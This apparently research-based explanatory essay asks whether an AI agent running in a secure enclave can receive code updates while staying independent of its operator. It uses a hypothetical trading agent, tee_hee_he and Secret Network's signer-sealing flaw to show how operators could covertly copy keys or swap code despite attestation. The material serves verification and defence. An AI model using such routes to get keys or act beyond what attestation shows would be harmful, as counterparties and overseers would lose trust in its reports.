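# Can an AI agent in a secure enclave receive code updates and still be independent of its operator?

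## What an enclave proves about an agent, and why updates put it in doubt

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and software tools carry them out: it places trades, answers messages, pays for services. Some person or firm builds and deploys it, and that party, the operator, normally has complete control. The operator can read the agent's passwords, rewrite its instructions, or log in to its accounts and post or pay in its name, and people who deal with the agent have no way to tell. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, list cases from the cryptocurrency world: developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and others who allegedly steered an agent's output to advertise tokens or approve salary payouts. (Their evidence is posts on X, so some caution is in order.)

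An AI agent can run inside a secure enclave, an area of a computer that the computer's owner cannot look into. The hardware can show outsiders which code is running there, and it can keep passwords and wallet keys from the agent's operator. But code has bugs and models become outdated, so the operator will eventually want to update them. Any update that gives new code access to the agent's keys may also let the operator regain the control it gave up.

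In a hypothetical example, a small firm has built a trading agent that runs in an enclave and controls a wallet with $1 million of cryptocurrency. The agent's counterparties, including a lender, have read its published code and are satisfied with it, but they want to know whether the firm can change it.

### Enclaves and measurements

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a region that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines). *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how current server chips do this. The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip. When an enclave starts, the chip generates a fresh key to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops. The host, meaning whoever runs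 the machine, sees only ciphertext. Intel's older system, SGX, isolates part of a single program. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, which suits ordinary cloud software better, according to *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025). Intel has dropped SGX from its latest desktop processors but still offers it on servers (*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, 2026).

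Isolation alone would do little for the lender, because an isolated region can hold any program. So the chip also computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code it loads. A hash is a short fixed-length number that changes completely if anyone alters even one byte of the input. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) describes Intel's method for SGX. While the enclave loads, the hardware logs the contents, position and security flags of every memory page. The SHA-256 hash of that log is the enclave's MRENCLAVE value. The hardware fixes this value before the enclave runs its first instruction, and the host's software cannot write to it.

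SGX records a second value, MRSIGNER, which is a hash of the public key of whoever signed the code, usually the developer. Correcting one typo in the agent's code changes MRENCLAVE, but MRSIGNER stays the same as long as the developer keeps using the same signing key.

A measurement is meaningful only once someone has linked it to source code. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a walkthrough on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, describes ways this link can break. A developer may deploy something other than the published code, or a compromised compiler may insert something during the build. The remedy is a reproducible build, which gives anyone who compiles the source a bit-identical program and therefore the same hash. The lender doesn't have to compile the source. Trask and colleagues observe that a single independent rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose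 a substitution. Reproducible builds are often not possible for complex applications, so the walkthrough proposes running the build inside an enclave instead.

### Attestation

A lender that wants proof before it extends credit can use the procedure that Anati and colleagues describe. It sends the agent a challenge containing a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The agent's enclave generates a new public and private key pair and puts the public key and its answer to the challenge in a small manifest. It then puts a hash of the manifest in a field of a report, and the processor fills in the rest, including MRENCLAVE and MRSIGNER. The Quoting Enclave, a special enclave on the same machine, checks the report and signs it with a key that no other software can use. The lender receives the signed result, called a quote, and checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate.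 It also checks that the nonce is its own and compares MRENCLAVE with the value that the public source code produces.

The lender now knows only that, at some moment after it sent the nonce, a genuine chip was running code with this hash, and that the code had the private key matching the public key in the manifest. The developer can tie the wallet to the code by having the agent put its wallet address into the same field. To rule out a second copy of the wallet key, the lender has to read the source and check that it generates the key inside the enclave and never outputs it.

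Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give the internet standards community's general names for the parties in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. The attester is the system under examination, the verifier checks the evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. The lender can be both verifier and relying party. If it uses a service to check the evidence, it has to trust that service as well.

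The lender also has to trust the code, the chip maker and whoever has physical access to the machine. Attestation shows which code is running, but *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that this is no evidence that the code is benign. The chip maker vouches for the chip's keys and supplies closed-source firmware that outsiders cannot rebuild. For Trask and colleagues, the guarantee amounts to an assumption that the host and the manufacturer will not collude. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) describes a more serious problem for the trading agent. An attestation quote certifies what is running but not where, and chip vendors leave attackers with physical access out of their threat models. Such an attacker may be able to extract the attestation keys and forge quotes. If the firm keeps the agent's server in its own office, the party the lender worries about has that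 access.

### Sealing

An enclave loses the contents of its memory when it stops, so if the wallet key were kept only there, a power cut would strand the $1 million for good. The enclave therefore encrypts the wallet key and writes it to the ordinary disk, a step that Intel's engineers call sealing. The chip derives the encryption key from secrets in its fuses, one of which Intel says it does not know (Intel, 2016), and from whichever of the enclave's two identities the developer chooses.

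Sealing a file to MRENCLAVE lets only identical code on the same machine open it, so a new build, which has a different MRENCLAVE, cannot. Anati and colleagues recommend this when a flawed version's secrets should not carry over to its replacement. Sealing to MRSIGNER lets other code from the same signer open the file on the same machine, so a new version can read what the old one saved. Version numbers let newer code get the keys of older versions, but not the reverse. Intel's simplified sealing function uses MRSIGNER, and developers need the fuller function to choose MRENCLAVE.

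Either way, the file is useless on any other machine. Zhou and colleagues consider this a serious defect, because the data is lost if the server fails. Their framework, dstack, replaces hardware sealing with a key manager, a service that also runs in enclaves. The key manager gives an application its keys on whatever machine it runs on, if its code is on an approved list. The list is stored in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that anyone can inspect.

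The sealing rule determines who chooses the agent's successor. If the firm sealed the wallet key to MRENCLAVE, nobody does. If it sealed the key to MRSIGNER, whoever has the firm's signing key chooses, and with a key manager, whoever can edit the approved list chooses.

### The keys and the code behind them

A blockchain accepts a transaction if the signature matches the wallet, whatever program produced it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, where "possession of the key equals unilateral control", and argues that it suits autonomous agents badly and that they should have spending caps and revocable permissions instead. For the lender, the agent is therefore whatever code can sign with that key. If new code takes over the same key, the agent keeps its address, its credit record and the $1 million. If the firm copies the key out of the enclave, it can trade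 in the agent's name at any time.

Accounts with passwords work the same way, but there is more to secure. Nous Research helped build tee_hee_he, an agent with exclusive control of its own Twitter account. It had to deal with password resets, linked phone numbers, connected apps and open sessions, each of which would have let a human back in.

Some products put only the key in an enclave. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes services in the style of Turnkey, a key-management company, where the agent runs elsewhere and requests signatures through an interface. The service can apply rules before it signs, such as value caps or a list of permitted destinations. This is a sensible defence against theft of the key, but it does little to show that the agent is independent, because the agent's code sits outside the enclave and the operator could replace the whole agent without changing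 anything the attestation covers. The signing rules would still apply to the replacement, assuming the operator cannot edit them too.

An attestation describes the code running at one moment, but the wallet key can pass to later versions. On Monday the lender runs the full check, finds the expected hash and extends credit. On Tuesday the firm releases a new version, which obtains the wallet key. Monday's quote is still genuine, but it describes only the old version. The wallet address is the same, and nothing on the blockchain reveals the change until the new code behaves differently. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that no protocol can fully eliminate this race condition, because a system's state can change immediately after it produces its evidence. A nonce shows that the evidence is recent, but it doesn't guarantee that the code will stay the same.

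The lender could demand a new quote before every loan, so that a changed hash would show up before any money left. This does nothing for loans already made, because the new code already controls the wallet by the time the lender sees the new hash. Repeated attestation can therefore detect a change but not prevent it. Zhou and colleagues argue that enclave platforms in general lack robust means to stop a developer from replacing a benign version with a malicious one. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), a paper about serving private models, proposes replacing the single decision to accept an attestation with an authorisation that has a stated validity and version, so that both parties approve each new release before it gets the key. The paper leaves this as future work.

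### Operator independence

"The firm can't touch the agent" is too vague for the lender to rely on. A claim of operator independence should state who cannot interfere with the agent, in what ways, and for how long.

The first blank matters because "the operator" is often several parties. In the example, the firm is the developer, which writes and signs the code, and a cloud company may be the host, which runs the machine. An enclave could shut out the cloud company completely while the firm kept the power to replace the code at will. The second blank here covers reading the agent's keys, changing its code and acting in its name. Switching the agent off doesn't count, because whoever runs the machine can always do that, whatever the update rules. The third blank can be anything from "ever" to "until the next release"; tee_hee_he's builders chose seven days.

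Several related ideas are easy to confuse with this kind of independence. Grigor and colleagues define host-independent autonomy, under which outsiders can authenticate every output they see and the host cannot covertly influence the agent's decisions, for instance by delaying or suppressing messages. This is a stronger requirement, and they do not claim that their own framework meets it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) discusses agents that earn enough to keep running even if the operator disappears, but a developer could still be able to rewrite an agent that pays its own server bills. Having a wallet does not make an agent independent either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that a wallet automates transactions by letting an agent make them without human approval, but people can still shut down the infrastructure it runs on.

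How the blanks can honestly be filled in depends on the update path, meaning any route by which different code, settings or a different model can come to control the agent's keys. Four questions bring out the differences between paths:

1. Who can start a change? It might be one employee with a signing key, a committee, a crowd of voters, or the agent itself.
2. Who can stop it once it has started?
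3. How much notice do outsiders get? What counts is the time between the moment the lender can find out and the moment the new code has the keys, because that is the time it has to call in its loan.
4. What trace remains? At best, a public record shows which code controlled the wallet on any given day, and the firm cannot edit it.

When an agent runs on an ordinary server, anyone at the firm with the server password can start a change, nobody outside the firm gets notice or can stop it, and the only record is whatever logs the firm keeps. Moving the agent into an enclave mainly improves the record, because new code has a new hash, which anyone who asks at the right moment will see. The update path still determines who can start a change, who can stop it and how much warning the lender gets.

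## Images that can never be changed

In the strictest design, nobody can change the agent. The firm's code generates the wallet key inside the enclave, seals it to MRENCLAVE, and never outputs it or passes it to another program. The firm's own later versions then cannot unseal the key, and neither can any program written by the cloud host or a thief.

This works because nobody can make a different program match a given hash. *MAGE* (Chen and Zhang, 2020), a paper about enclaves that check each other's identity, assumes an attacker who controls all software outside the enclave, including the operating system, and can launch any enclave she likes. She still cannot build an enclave whose measurement, or hash, matches a value fixed in advance. To get the trading agent's hash, she would have to run the trading agent's code, which will not give her the key.

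### What an outsider may conclude

If the agent's image can never change, the lender needs to check its attestation quote only once. No other code can obtain the wallet key, so the lender can conclude that only the published code has signed with this wallet since the enclave created the key, and that this will remain true for as long as the wallet exists. If the firm can update the agent, the lender can't draw this permanent conclusion, because a quote checked on Monday doesn't show what code will control the wallet on Tuesday.

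The conclusion holds only if the firm has published the source code, the build is reproducible, and the lender, or someone it trusts, has read the code. *Verifying TEE Applications* stresses that a verified build guarantees "build integrity, not code quality", so the code still has to be read. When the enclave is a whole virtual machine, there is also an operating system to check. *Truth of AI Agent*, a post by Phala Network, a company that develops the dstack framework, lists what an outsider has to verify in that case: the hardware is genuine, the machine booted from a known disk image, the image has no backdoor, and after booting it loads only the declared program.

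The hardware must also be sound. Chen and Zhang assume this, and also that the enclave's code has no memory-corruption bugs and does not leak secrets through side channels (patterns of timing or memory access that an observer can measure). The assumptions about the code need to hold only until the next release if the firm can patch its agent, but permanently if the agent is frozen. Intel can repair some flaws in its chips with microcode patches, which don't change the enclave's hash, but nobody can fix a leak discovered later in a frozen agent's own code.

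### An agent with an expiry date

Members of Nous Research and of the Teleport and Flashbots teams released tee_hee_he in October 2024. It is the best-known attempt at an agent that its own makers could not interfere with. It posted on Twitter every 30 minutes and had an Ethereum wallet. It ran on Intel TDX, so the measurement covered a whole virtual machine.

The wallet was easy to secure because the enclave generated the private key and the code never released it. The Twitter account was harder because it already existed and humans knew its password. Nous Research describes how the agent took it over. The builders gave the enclave the login details of an email account. The enclave opened a browser, checked that the email account had no recovery options and replaced its password with one it generated. It then logged in to Twitter, changed that password too, switched the account to the email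 address it now controlled, and removed the remaining ways to get in. Immediately after the password reset, it produced its attestation quote and put the Twitter username in the field that the application controls. A genuine quote with that username could therefore exist only after the takeover. The virtual machine had no root login and no SSH server, which administrators usually use to access a remote machine.

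On this basis the builders wrote that they "truly cannot tamper with or modify this AI". But they added that they could shut down the single machine that ran the agent. They also wrote that seven days after launch, the code would print the account's credentials to a debug log, so that the human administrator could recover the account or give it to a new AI owner.

The claim was true for a week. On day six the builders could not post as tee_hee_he, and on day eight they could. The hash was the same on both days, and a fresh quote would have been genuine on both. A measurement identifies which program is running, but a program can do different things on different dates, and this one was written from the start to end its own independence after a week. The builders disclosed this and called the project a social experiment, so nobody who read the post or the code had reason to feel misled. But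 someone who only compared the hash in the quote with the hash of the published build would have found a match and not learned that the independence would end.

The release also seems to have covered only part of what the agent owned. According to the post, the code prints the account credentials, but the wallet's private key never leaves the enclave. If both statements are accurate, a person could take over the Twitter account after a week but not any ether in the wallet.

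A lender reading the trading agent's source should therefore look for every route by which the key or the money can leave, and for every date or counter that changes what the code does. If it finds a timed release, it also needs to check where the code gets the time, because a host that could give the enclave a false date could trigger the release early. The lender should also look for any command that the code carries out when it has a particular signature, because an image that can never be changed could still contain a line that sends the whole balance to the firm on request.

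tee_hee_he also had a weakness unrelated to the hash. Its language model ran outside the enclave, on a service called OpenRouter, and the builders said they were trusting that service to run the model faithfully.

### How a frozen agent fails

Suppose an exchange that the trading agent uses starts sending its prices in a new format, and the agent's code crashes when it reads them. The machine restarts the agent, which opens its sealed file, connects to the exchange and crashes again. The firm's programmers may find the error in an afternoon, but their corrected version cannot open the file, so the $1 million stays in a wallet that no working program can use. The only exception is if the original code already had a way to hand its key to an approved successor, in which case the image was not strictly frozen.

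A bug that does not crash the agent can be worse. If an attacker finds a way to trick the agent into bad trades, the firm can only let the losses continue or switch the machine off, which strands the remaining funds until the firm risks switching it on again. The total losses from bugs like this grow with every year the agent runs.

A burnt-out processor also destroys the wallet, since the sealed file opens only on that machine. An operator who cannot steal the money can therefore wreck the machine on purpose so that nobody gets it, which might matter to a lender in a dispute.

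The firm could partly remedy this problem without changing the code by writing its agent to pass the wallet key to an identical enclave on a second machine, and perhaps a third. Two enclaves that run identical code can recognise each other easily, because each only has to compare the other's measurement with its own. Chen and Zhang mention an earlier protocol that used this principle to clone systems protected by a different security chip. The firm would have to include this feature in the original image, since it can't add it later. The code would also need a rule for deciding which copy is in charge, because two live copies could sign conflicting trades from the same wallet.

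Even an update that has nothing to do with trading would cut the agent off from its money and memory. If the firm replaced a software library to fix a known security hole, the new version would trade by the same logic, but the wallet key, the exchange passwords and the record of open positions would all stay sealed.

### Why MAGE leaves updates out

Some designers choose to accept these drawbacks. *MAGE* deals with enclaves from different developers who trust each other's code but not each other. Each enclave needs to know the other's measurement, which is a hash, before it shares a secret, but the developers can't simply write each measurement into the other enclave's code. Writing B's hash into A changes A's hash, so the copy of A's hash in B is now wrong, and correcting it changes B's hash.

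Chen and Zhang avoid this circularity by using the fact that SHA-256 processes its input in order. Anyone who has the intermediate result after the first part of a program, plus the remaining part, can finish the calculation without seeing the first part. Every enclave in the group therefore ends with the same block of data, which lists each member's intermediate result from just before the block begins. To find another member's measurement, an enclave continues the calculation from that member's entry over the shared block to get the full hash. One 4-kilobyte page has room for 85 enclaves, and each calculation took about 22 microseconds on the researchers' laptop.

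The drawback is that no enclave in the group can be updated alone. If one developer corrects a typo, that enclave's entry in the shared block changes, and all the other developers have to rebuild and redeploy their enclaves. Chen and Zhang write that the lack of support for updates "is intended". They trust measurements rather than developers, and changing an enclave changes both its identity and the grounds for trusting it. Somebody should therefore inspect the new version before the rest of the group interacts with it again. They compare enclave applications to blockchain applications, which are also hard to patch after deployment, and leave easier updates to future work.

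This is a convincing argument against silent updates, because the lender would not need an enclave if the firm's reputation were enough. But it only justifies requiring a new inspection after each change, which is a weaker requirement than banning changes. An update path that gave the lender time to read the new code before that code received the wallet key would address the same concern, provided that the lender used the time and could leave if it disliked what it found.

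### Replacing the agent instead of updating it

The firm can fix bugs by publishing a second agent and leaving the frozen one unchanged. Version 2 generates its own key, so it has its own wallet address, and version 1 keeps running as before. The lender reads the new code and decides whether to deal with version 2. Anything held by version 1 stays there until the people concerned move it.

Developers of immutable smart contracts already work this way, and *The Republic*, a governance proposal on the forum of the blockchain project Aztec, sets out how to do it for many users at once. *The Republic* concerns a rollup, a system that processes transactions away from the Ethereum blockchain and records the results there. The users' deposits sit on Ethereum in a contract called a portal. If nobody can change the portal, people who want a newer rollup have to move their money to a new portal, and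 the proposal lets them share the cost:

1. Someone deploys a new portal, with a matching contract on the new rollup.
2. Each user who wants to leave sends a "migrate" transaction on the old rollup, which adds the user's balance to a list.
3. When the list is long enough, anyone can send the old portal one message with the total amount and a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list.
4. The old portal transfers the total to the new one and passes on the fingerprint.
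5. Each user claims a share on the new rollup, which checks the claim against the fingerprint.

To move, a user makes two transactions and splits the cost of the expensive transfer with the other users who are leaving. Users who ignore the announcement keep their money where it was, but anyone who leaves late has fewer people to split the cost with. If the parties that order transactions on the old rollup try to block departures, users can force their way out through Ethereum at a higher price. *The Republic* concedes that migrating everything at every upgrade is impractical, so it lets portals choose to follow a governing body instead.

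The trading agent would need the same kind of exit from the start. Version 1 cannot contain version 2's address, because that address will not exist until version 2 first runs. If version 1 later accepts an address from the firm and sends the $1 million there, the firm has an update path. It would be better for version 1 to repay its loans on request and return each depositor's money to the account it came from. The depositors can then put it into version 2 or keep it. This exit depends on version 1 still working, so depositors could not withdraw their money after a crash, when they would most want to. Holding the money in a smart contract with its own withdrawal rule would avoid that problem.

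Replacement does very well on the four questions. The firm can start a change whenever it likes, each user can refuse it, the notice period has no limit, and the blockchain shows two addresses with separate histories. The main loss is continuity, since version 2 has no credit record and a counterparty that pays the old address out of habit may be sending money to a machine the firm has switched off.

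Some assets also can't be duplicated. The firm can generate a second wallet key for free, but there was only one tee_hee_he account on Twitter. Its seven-day release was a way to pass that account to a successor, but people had to handle the credentials during the transfer. A new enclave could reset the passwords and issue a new attestation quote, which would restore the claim of independence from then on, but followers would have had to trust the builders for the period in between.

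### Unchangeable code in court

An American court considered whether anyone owns code that nobody can change in a case about Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that pools many users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot link a deposit to a withdrawal. The developers could at first change the pool contracts, but in 2020 they gave up that ability in a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, after which at least twenty contracts were permanently fixed. North Korean hackers were among the users, and in 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, prohibited Americans from dealing with the contracts. Six users challenged the ban in court.

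The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit decided for the users in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* on 26 November 2024, with Judge Willett (2024) writing the opinion. The sanctions statute lets the President block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. The court read property in its ordinary sense, as something that can be owned, and ownership normally includes the right to keep others out. Nobody can keep anyone out of the pool contracts. They kept running under the sanctions, and the hackers could still withdraw from them.

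As a fallback, the Treasury argued that its own regulations count "contracts" and "services" as property. The panel answered that a contract needs two parties, and an immutable program has no operator to be the second. It also rejected the claim that the code was a service, because the code involves no human effort and is closer to a tool. The lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can restock, move or unplug it, while Tornado Cash's developers could do none of these things to the pools.

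The frozen trading agent resembles the pool contracts in that nobody can change its code or take its key. But the contracts run on a network of independent computers, while the agent runs on a machine that somebody owns and can unplug. On the panel's reasoning, the agent looks more like the vending machine. This is only an inference, since the court was not considering enclaves or AI agents, but a firm that hoped to use *Van Loon* to disclaim its agent would have to explain why the owner's ability to unplug the machine doesn't matter.

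The ruling interprets one statute and covers only the contracts that nobody could alter; Tornado Cash had others that could still be changed. The panel did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that the government could sanction, or whether it had an "interest" in the code. It acknowledged the drawbacks of leaving uncontrollable technology outside the sanctions regime, but said that fixing the statute was up to Congress. The law firm BCLP, in *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, says that many groups running decentralised networks keep some control over them, in which case the court's reasoning would probably not apply.

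The government lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025. According to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*, the Treasury attributed this to a review of "novel legal and policy issues". On the same day, the U.S. Department of Justice told the trial court in its *Notice* (2025) that the case was now moot. The users objected that removal from the list was not enough, and in late April the judge ruled that the designation had been unlawful. Keely (2025) reported in *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions* that his order permanently bars the Treasury from enforcing the designation.

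The developers still faced legal trouble after giving up control of the code. In August 2025 a jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. It could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. CVJ.CH's *Tornado Cash*, a Swiss news report, gives 26 April 2027 as the date for a retrial on those charges, which together carry up to 40 years in prison. When the report was published, the judge had not yet ruled on Storm's request to set aside the conviction.

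## Upgrades signed by the developer

The firm can avoid most of the problems of a frozen agent if the agent's code seals the wallet key to MRSIGNER, the signer's identity, instead of MRENCLAVE. Any later program that the firm signs with the same signing key can then open the sealed file. When the exchange changes its price format, the firm signs a corrected build and starts it on the same machine, where it opens the file and continues trading from the same wallet. The old version doesn't have to approve the new one, or even work, so the firm can update an agent that crashes at startup as easily as a healthy one.

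Intel notes that the rule also lets a developer share sealed data between entirely different applications, not just between versions of one agent. The developer can narrow the rule with a product number and a security version number, which also go into the key, but it assigns both numbers itself. In practice, a program needs only the developer's signature to open the file on that machine.

### Signed images on Amazon's enclaves

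Other platforms have a similar option. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves cannot seal anything to disk. Turnkey's *Verifiable Foundations* (2025) explains that memory is their only storage and every restart clears it. A trading agent on Nitro would have to get its wallet key from outside each time it started, for example from AWS KMS, Amazon's key management service. The firm stores the encrypted wallet key and writes a policy stating which enclaves may have it decrypted. The enclave sends KMS an attestation document, and KMS compares the measurements in it with the policy.

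AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists the measurements that a policy can use. PCR0 is a hash of the enclave's whole image file, so a policy that requires a particular PCR0 admits only that exact build, much like sealing to MRENCLAVE. PCR8 is a hash of the certificate that the developer used to sign the image, so a policy that requires a particular PCR8 admits every image signed with that certificate. AWS recommends PCR8 for this flexibility, in combination with PCR3, which identifies the permissions role of the server that hosts the enclave. Neither PCR3 nor PCR8 fixes the code, so a lender can't rely on KMS's check of the two to ensure that only a particular build gets the wallet key.

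An SGX chip can open a sealed file with no outside help, but a Nitro enclave has to send a request to KMS, so the firm cannot open the file entirely offline. This helps the lender only a little, because the lender doesn't see the requests. Unless the firm has given up its right to edit the policy, it could start with a strict PCR0 rule and relax it later.

### What Secret Network's developer could do

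The best-documented case of developer-signed upgrades is Secret Network, a blockchain whose smart contracts work on encrypted data. Its nodes, the computers that run the network, decrypt and process that data inside SGX enclaves. They all need the same keys, which come from a single 256-bit random number called the consensus seed. According to Secret Network's documentation, the first node generated the seed inside its enclave and sealed it to MRSIGNER in a local file. A new node that proves it has a genuine enclave receives the seed in encrypted form and, according to Secret Network's *Full Node Boostrap*, also seals its copy to MRSIGNER. The signer was SCRT Labs, which develops the network's software.

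Andrew Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, pointed out the consequence on the network's forum in March 2023. *SGXonerated* (Jean-Louis, Li and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed paper he co-wrote, explains it in a review of the code of four blockchains that rely on enclaves. SCRT Labs could write a program that opened the sealed file and printed the seed, sign it with its ordinary signing key, and run it on a node of its own, which would already have a sealed copy of the seed. Because the program had the right signature, the chip would supply the sealing key. With the seed, the company could decrypt every transaction on the network, including old ones, because the encrypted records are public and permanent.

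The company could take all these steps alone, without sending a transaction, replacing the software on other people's nodes or connecting the machine to the internet. The other nodes would keep running the approved version, and their attestations would be genuine.

SCRT Labs also had no way to prove that it had never used the backdoor. It could produce any number of attestations, but none would show what else it had run on another machine in the past. Jean-Louis and colleagues do not allege that the company used the backdoor, which they call unintentional. They found from the code that the company could do so, and nobody seems to dispute this. Secret Network's own documentation page, *Network level*, states that SCRT Labs could obtain the seed by actions that are neither controllable nor visible on the blockchain.

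### Why the network accepted this in 2020

Before launch, Secret Network's developers planned to use MRENCLAVE, the stricter option, for everything, according to a reply in *Tradeoffs Discussion*, the forum thread about Miller's criticism. But every upgrade would then have required the old enclave to pass the seed to the new one, and a mistake in that step could have left the whole network unable to read its data.

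SCRT Labs' *Request for Feedback*, which proposed a rule change in October 2023, estimates that doing it properly would have delayed launch by "at least 6 months, possibly a year". Private smart contracts went live in September 2020, so the delay would have pushed them into 2021. The company made this estimate three years later and had an interest in showing that its choice was reasonable. Still, the figure is believable, because the company later took several months to write the migration code, even with a running network and years of experience.

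The rule also meant that only SCRT Labs could produce an enclave that worked on the live network. Volunteers could read and compile the enclave's source code, but their builds could not access the seed without the company's signature.

Secret Network held public votes on upgrades. In the usual process on blockchains, as Jean-Louis and colleagues describe it, developers publish a proposed version, the validators (the nodes that produce blocks) vote on it, and the new rules take effect on a set date, after which any node that has not updated is cut off. This works well for rules that all nodes have to follow together, because if a developer tried to create extra coins for itself, the other nodes would reject its blocks. But reading a secret doesn't require other nodes to cooperate. Although the vote determined which version the validators would run, the enclaves checked only the developer's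 signature before opening the sealed file. SCRT Labs could therefore have read the seed even if it had lost every vote.

Two of the other platforms in the paper, Oasis and Phala, already sealed data to the exact code, and their enclaves checked for approval on the blockchain before an upgrade. The fourth, Obscuro, used the signer rule on its public test network but promised, after the researchers contacted it, to change this before launch. *Secret Network v 1.18* announces a similar approved handover that Secret Network has since developed.

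Changing the sealing rule doesn't protect a secret that has already been copied. Any copy of the seed made under the old rule would still work, so Secret Network's developers also planned to replace the seed. A new seed protects future data, but anyone who has the old one can still read the old data. Similarly, if the firm launches the trading agent with signer sealing and switches to the strict rule a year later, the lender can't know whether the firm copied the wallet key during that year. The agent would have to generate a new key under the strict rule and move the $1 million to the new address.

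### Reputation and open source

The firm's reputation gives some protection against open theft, since stealing from its own agent could ruin it. If the whole $1 million left the wallet one night, people would suspect the firm, although it could blame a bug or a flaw in the chip. Reputation gives much less protection against secret copying, since nobody can punish a firm for something they cannot observe. In its 2023 proposal, SCRT Labs wrote that the change would end its ability to decrypt the network's data at will, and added "not that we ever did". This may well be true, but nobody outside the company can check it. Reputation is also no defence if a thief steals the signing key or a court orders the firm to use it.

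The firm can take ordinary precautions against theft of its signing key. Intel describes a two-step method in which the developer takes the material to be signed from the build machine to a separate facility, signs it there and brings the signature back. The key is then never on a programmer's laptop, but the firm can still use it.

If the source code is published, a careful lender can tell whether the firm has this power by reading the single line where the developer chooses the sealing rule. But the firm can also sign programs it hasn't published, and the chip doesn't check whether a signed program's code is public.

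### Reproducible builds

Reproducible builds tie the running program to that published code. They can also protect an honest developer from being tricked. If malware on the firm's build machine altered the agent during compilation, the firm might sign the altered program without noticing. *Malware in the SGX supply chain* (2019) proposes a defence against this:

1. Several machines build the enclave independently.
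2. Each of them submits its result to a smart contract, which accepts one submission per registered account, so that an attacker can't win by inventing extra builders.
3. The contract selects the measurement that the majority produced.
4. The signing facility signs that one.

An attacker now has to corrupt most of the builders, and the contract publicly records the measurement they agreed on. However, the procedure works only if the developer signs nothing else. A developer who wants to copy a wallet key can skip the builders, compile a program privately and sign it, and the chip will treat it like the official one.

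### Splitting the signing key

The firm could divide the signing key among several people, so that no individual can approve a program alone. How much this helps the lender depends on who they are. Suppose five people have shares and any three can sign. If three of them work for the firm, the firm can still sign whatever it likes. If only two do, the firm needs the consent of at least one outsider, although the three outsiders could also sign without the firm. The lender might ask for a share, but it would then have to review every release it helped approve.

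Splitting only the signature does not solve the offline problem, since any three who agree can sign a program that reveals the wallet key and run it on the agent's machine without telling anyone. *Manifest sets and share sets*, from the key-management company Turnkey, describes a more thorough arrangement, now in private beta, that separates the approval of code from custody of the application's main key. One group approves a manifest, a file that specifies the program's hash, its settings and the members of both groups. The software in the enclave refuses to start the program without enough signatures. Members of the other group each have an encrypted share of the main key. They check the enclave's attestation, confirm that it has started from an approved manifest, and send it their shares, which it combines in its memory. Turnkey's own staff rebuild each new release from source and compare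 the result with the measurement before the enclave receives its key.

Every upgrade repeats both steps. The main key stays the same, so version 2 can read what version 1 encrypted. The approvals stay attached to the deployment, so anyone verifying the application can see who signed. This is considerably better than relying on a single signing key, because shipping new code requires several people and leaves a record.

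In Turnkey's worked example, three of a company's engineers can approve code and three members of its security team hold shares of the key, and any two in each group are enough. This protects the company from a stolen laptop but does little to protect a lender from the company. Turnkey describes the share threshold as protection against a minority of the people holding shares. If two of the three in the example secretly pooled their shares outside an enclave, they could rebuild the key, and the record of approved manifests would not show it. Turnkey's quickstart setup for demonstrations needs only one approver and uses a publicly known key, so the lender should check the actual settings before relying on the design.

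Splitting the key also brings back some of the danger of a frozen agent. If too many shareholders lose their shares, no enclave can rebuild the key and the money is stuck. Turnkey therefore advises setting the threshold comfortably below the number of members, but a lower threshold makes collusion easier.

### Accepting only one exact version

The lender could instead protect itself by dealing only with the agent whose MRENCLAVE value it has checked. Version 2 would then fail the lender's next check, even if the firm released it openly. This is much better than comparing only MRSIGNER, which would let the lender accept any program the firm has signed.

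It also protects some information completely. Each time the agent starts, its enclave can generate a fresh encryption key pair, include the public key in its quote, and never write the private key to disk. If the lender encrypts a message with that public key, the firm cannot read it by signing another program, because there is no sealed copy of the private key for that program to open.

The wallet key, however, has to survive restarts, so a sealed copy is kept on disk. The lender can verify that the approved version is running and can use the wallet, but not that no other program has opened the sealed file. The firm could use another program to copy the key, and the next day the lender would still receive a valid quote from the approved version, which would be running unchanged. Six months later, the firm could sign a transaction from an ordinary laptop, and nobody could distinguish it from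 one the agent had signed.

### The trading agent under signed upgrades

Anyone with both the firm's signing key and access to the agent's machine can start an upgrade. The firm has both, since it rents the server and installs the software on it. A thief would need both, so the enclave still protects the wallet against an intruder who breaks into the server but doesn't get the signing key.

If the developer alone holds the signing key, nobody outside the firm can reliably stop it from installing a harmful update. The cloud company can switch off the machine, but it has no good way to tell a routine bug fix from a program that prints the wallet key. If the key is split so that the firm's members can't reach the signing threshold alone, the outside members can block an update by refusing to sign.

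The firm decides what notice, if any, the lender gets. Without notice, the lender discovers an open upgrade only at its next check, when the hash has changed and the new code already has the wallet key. If the firm instead runs a program privately to copy the key, the lender never finds out, because the program leaves nothing that an outsider could inspect. The firm could publish the hash of every release in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can rewrite, but the signer rule would still let an unlisted program open the file.

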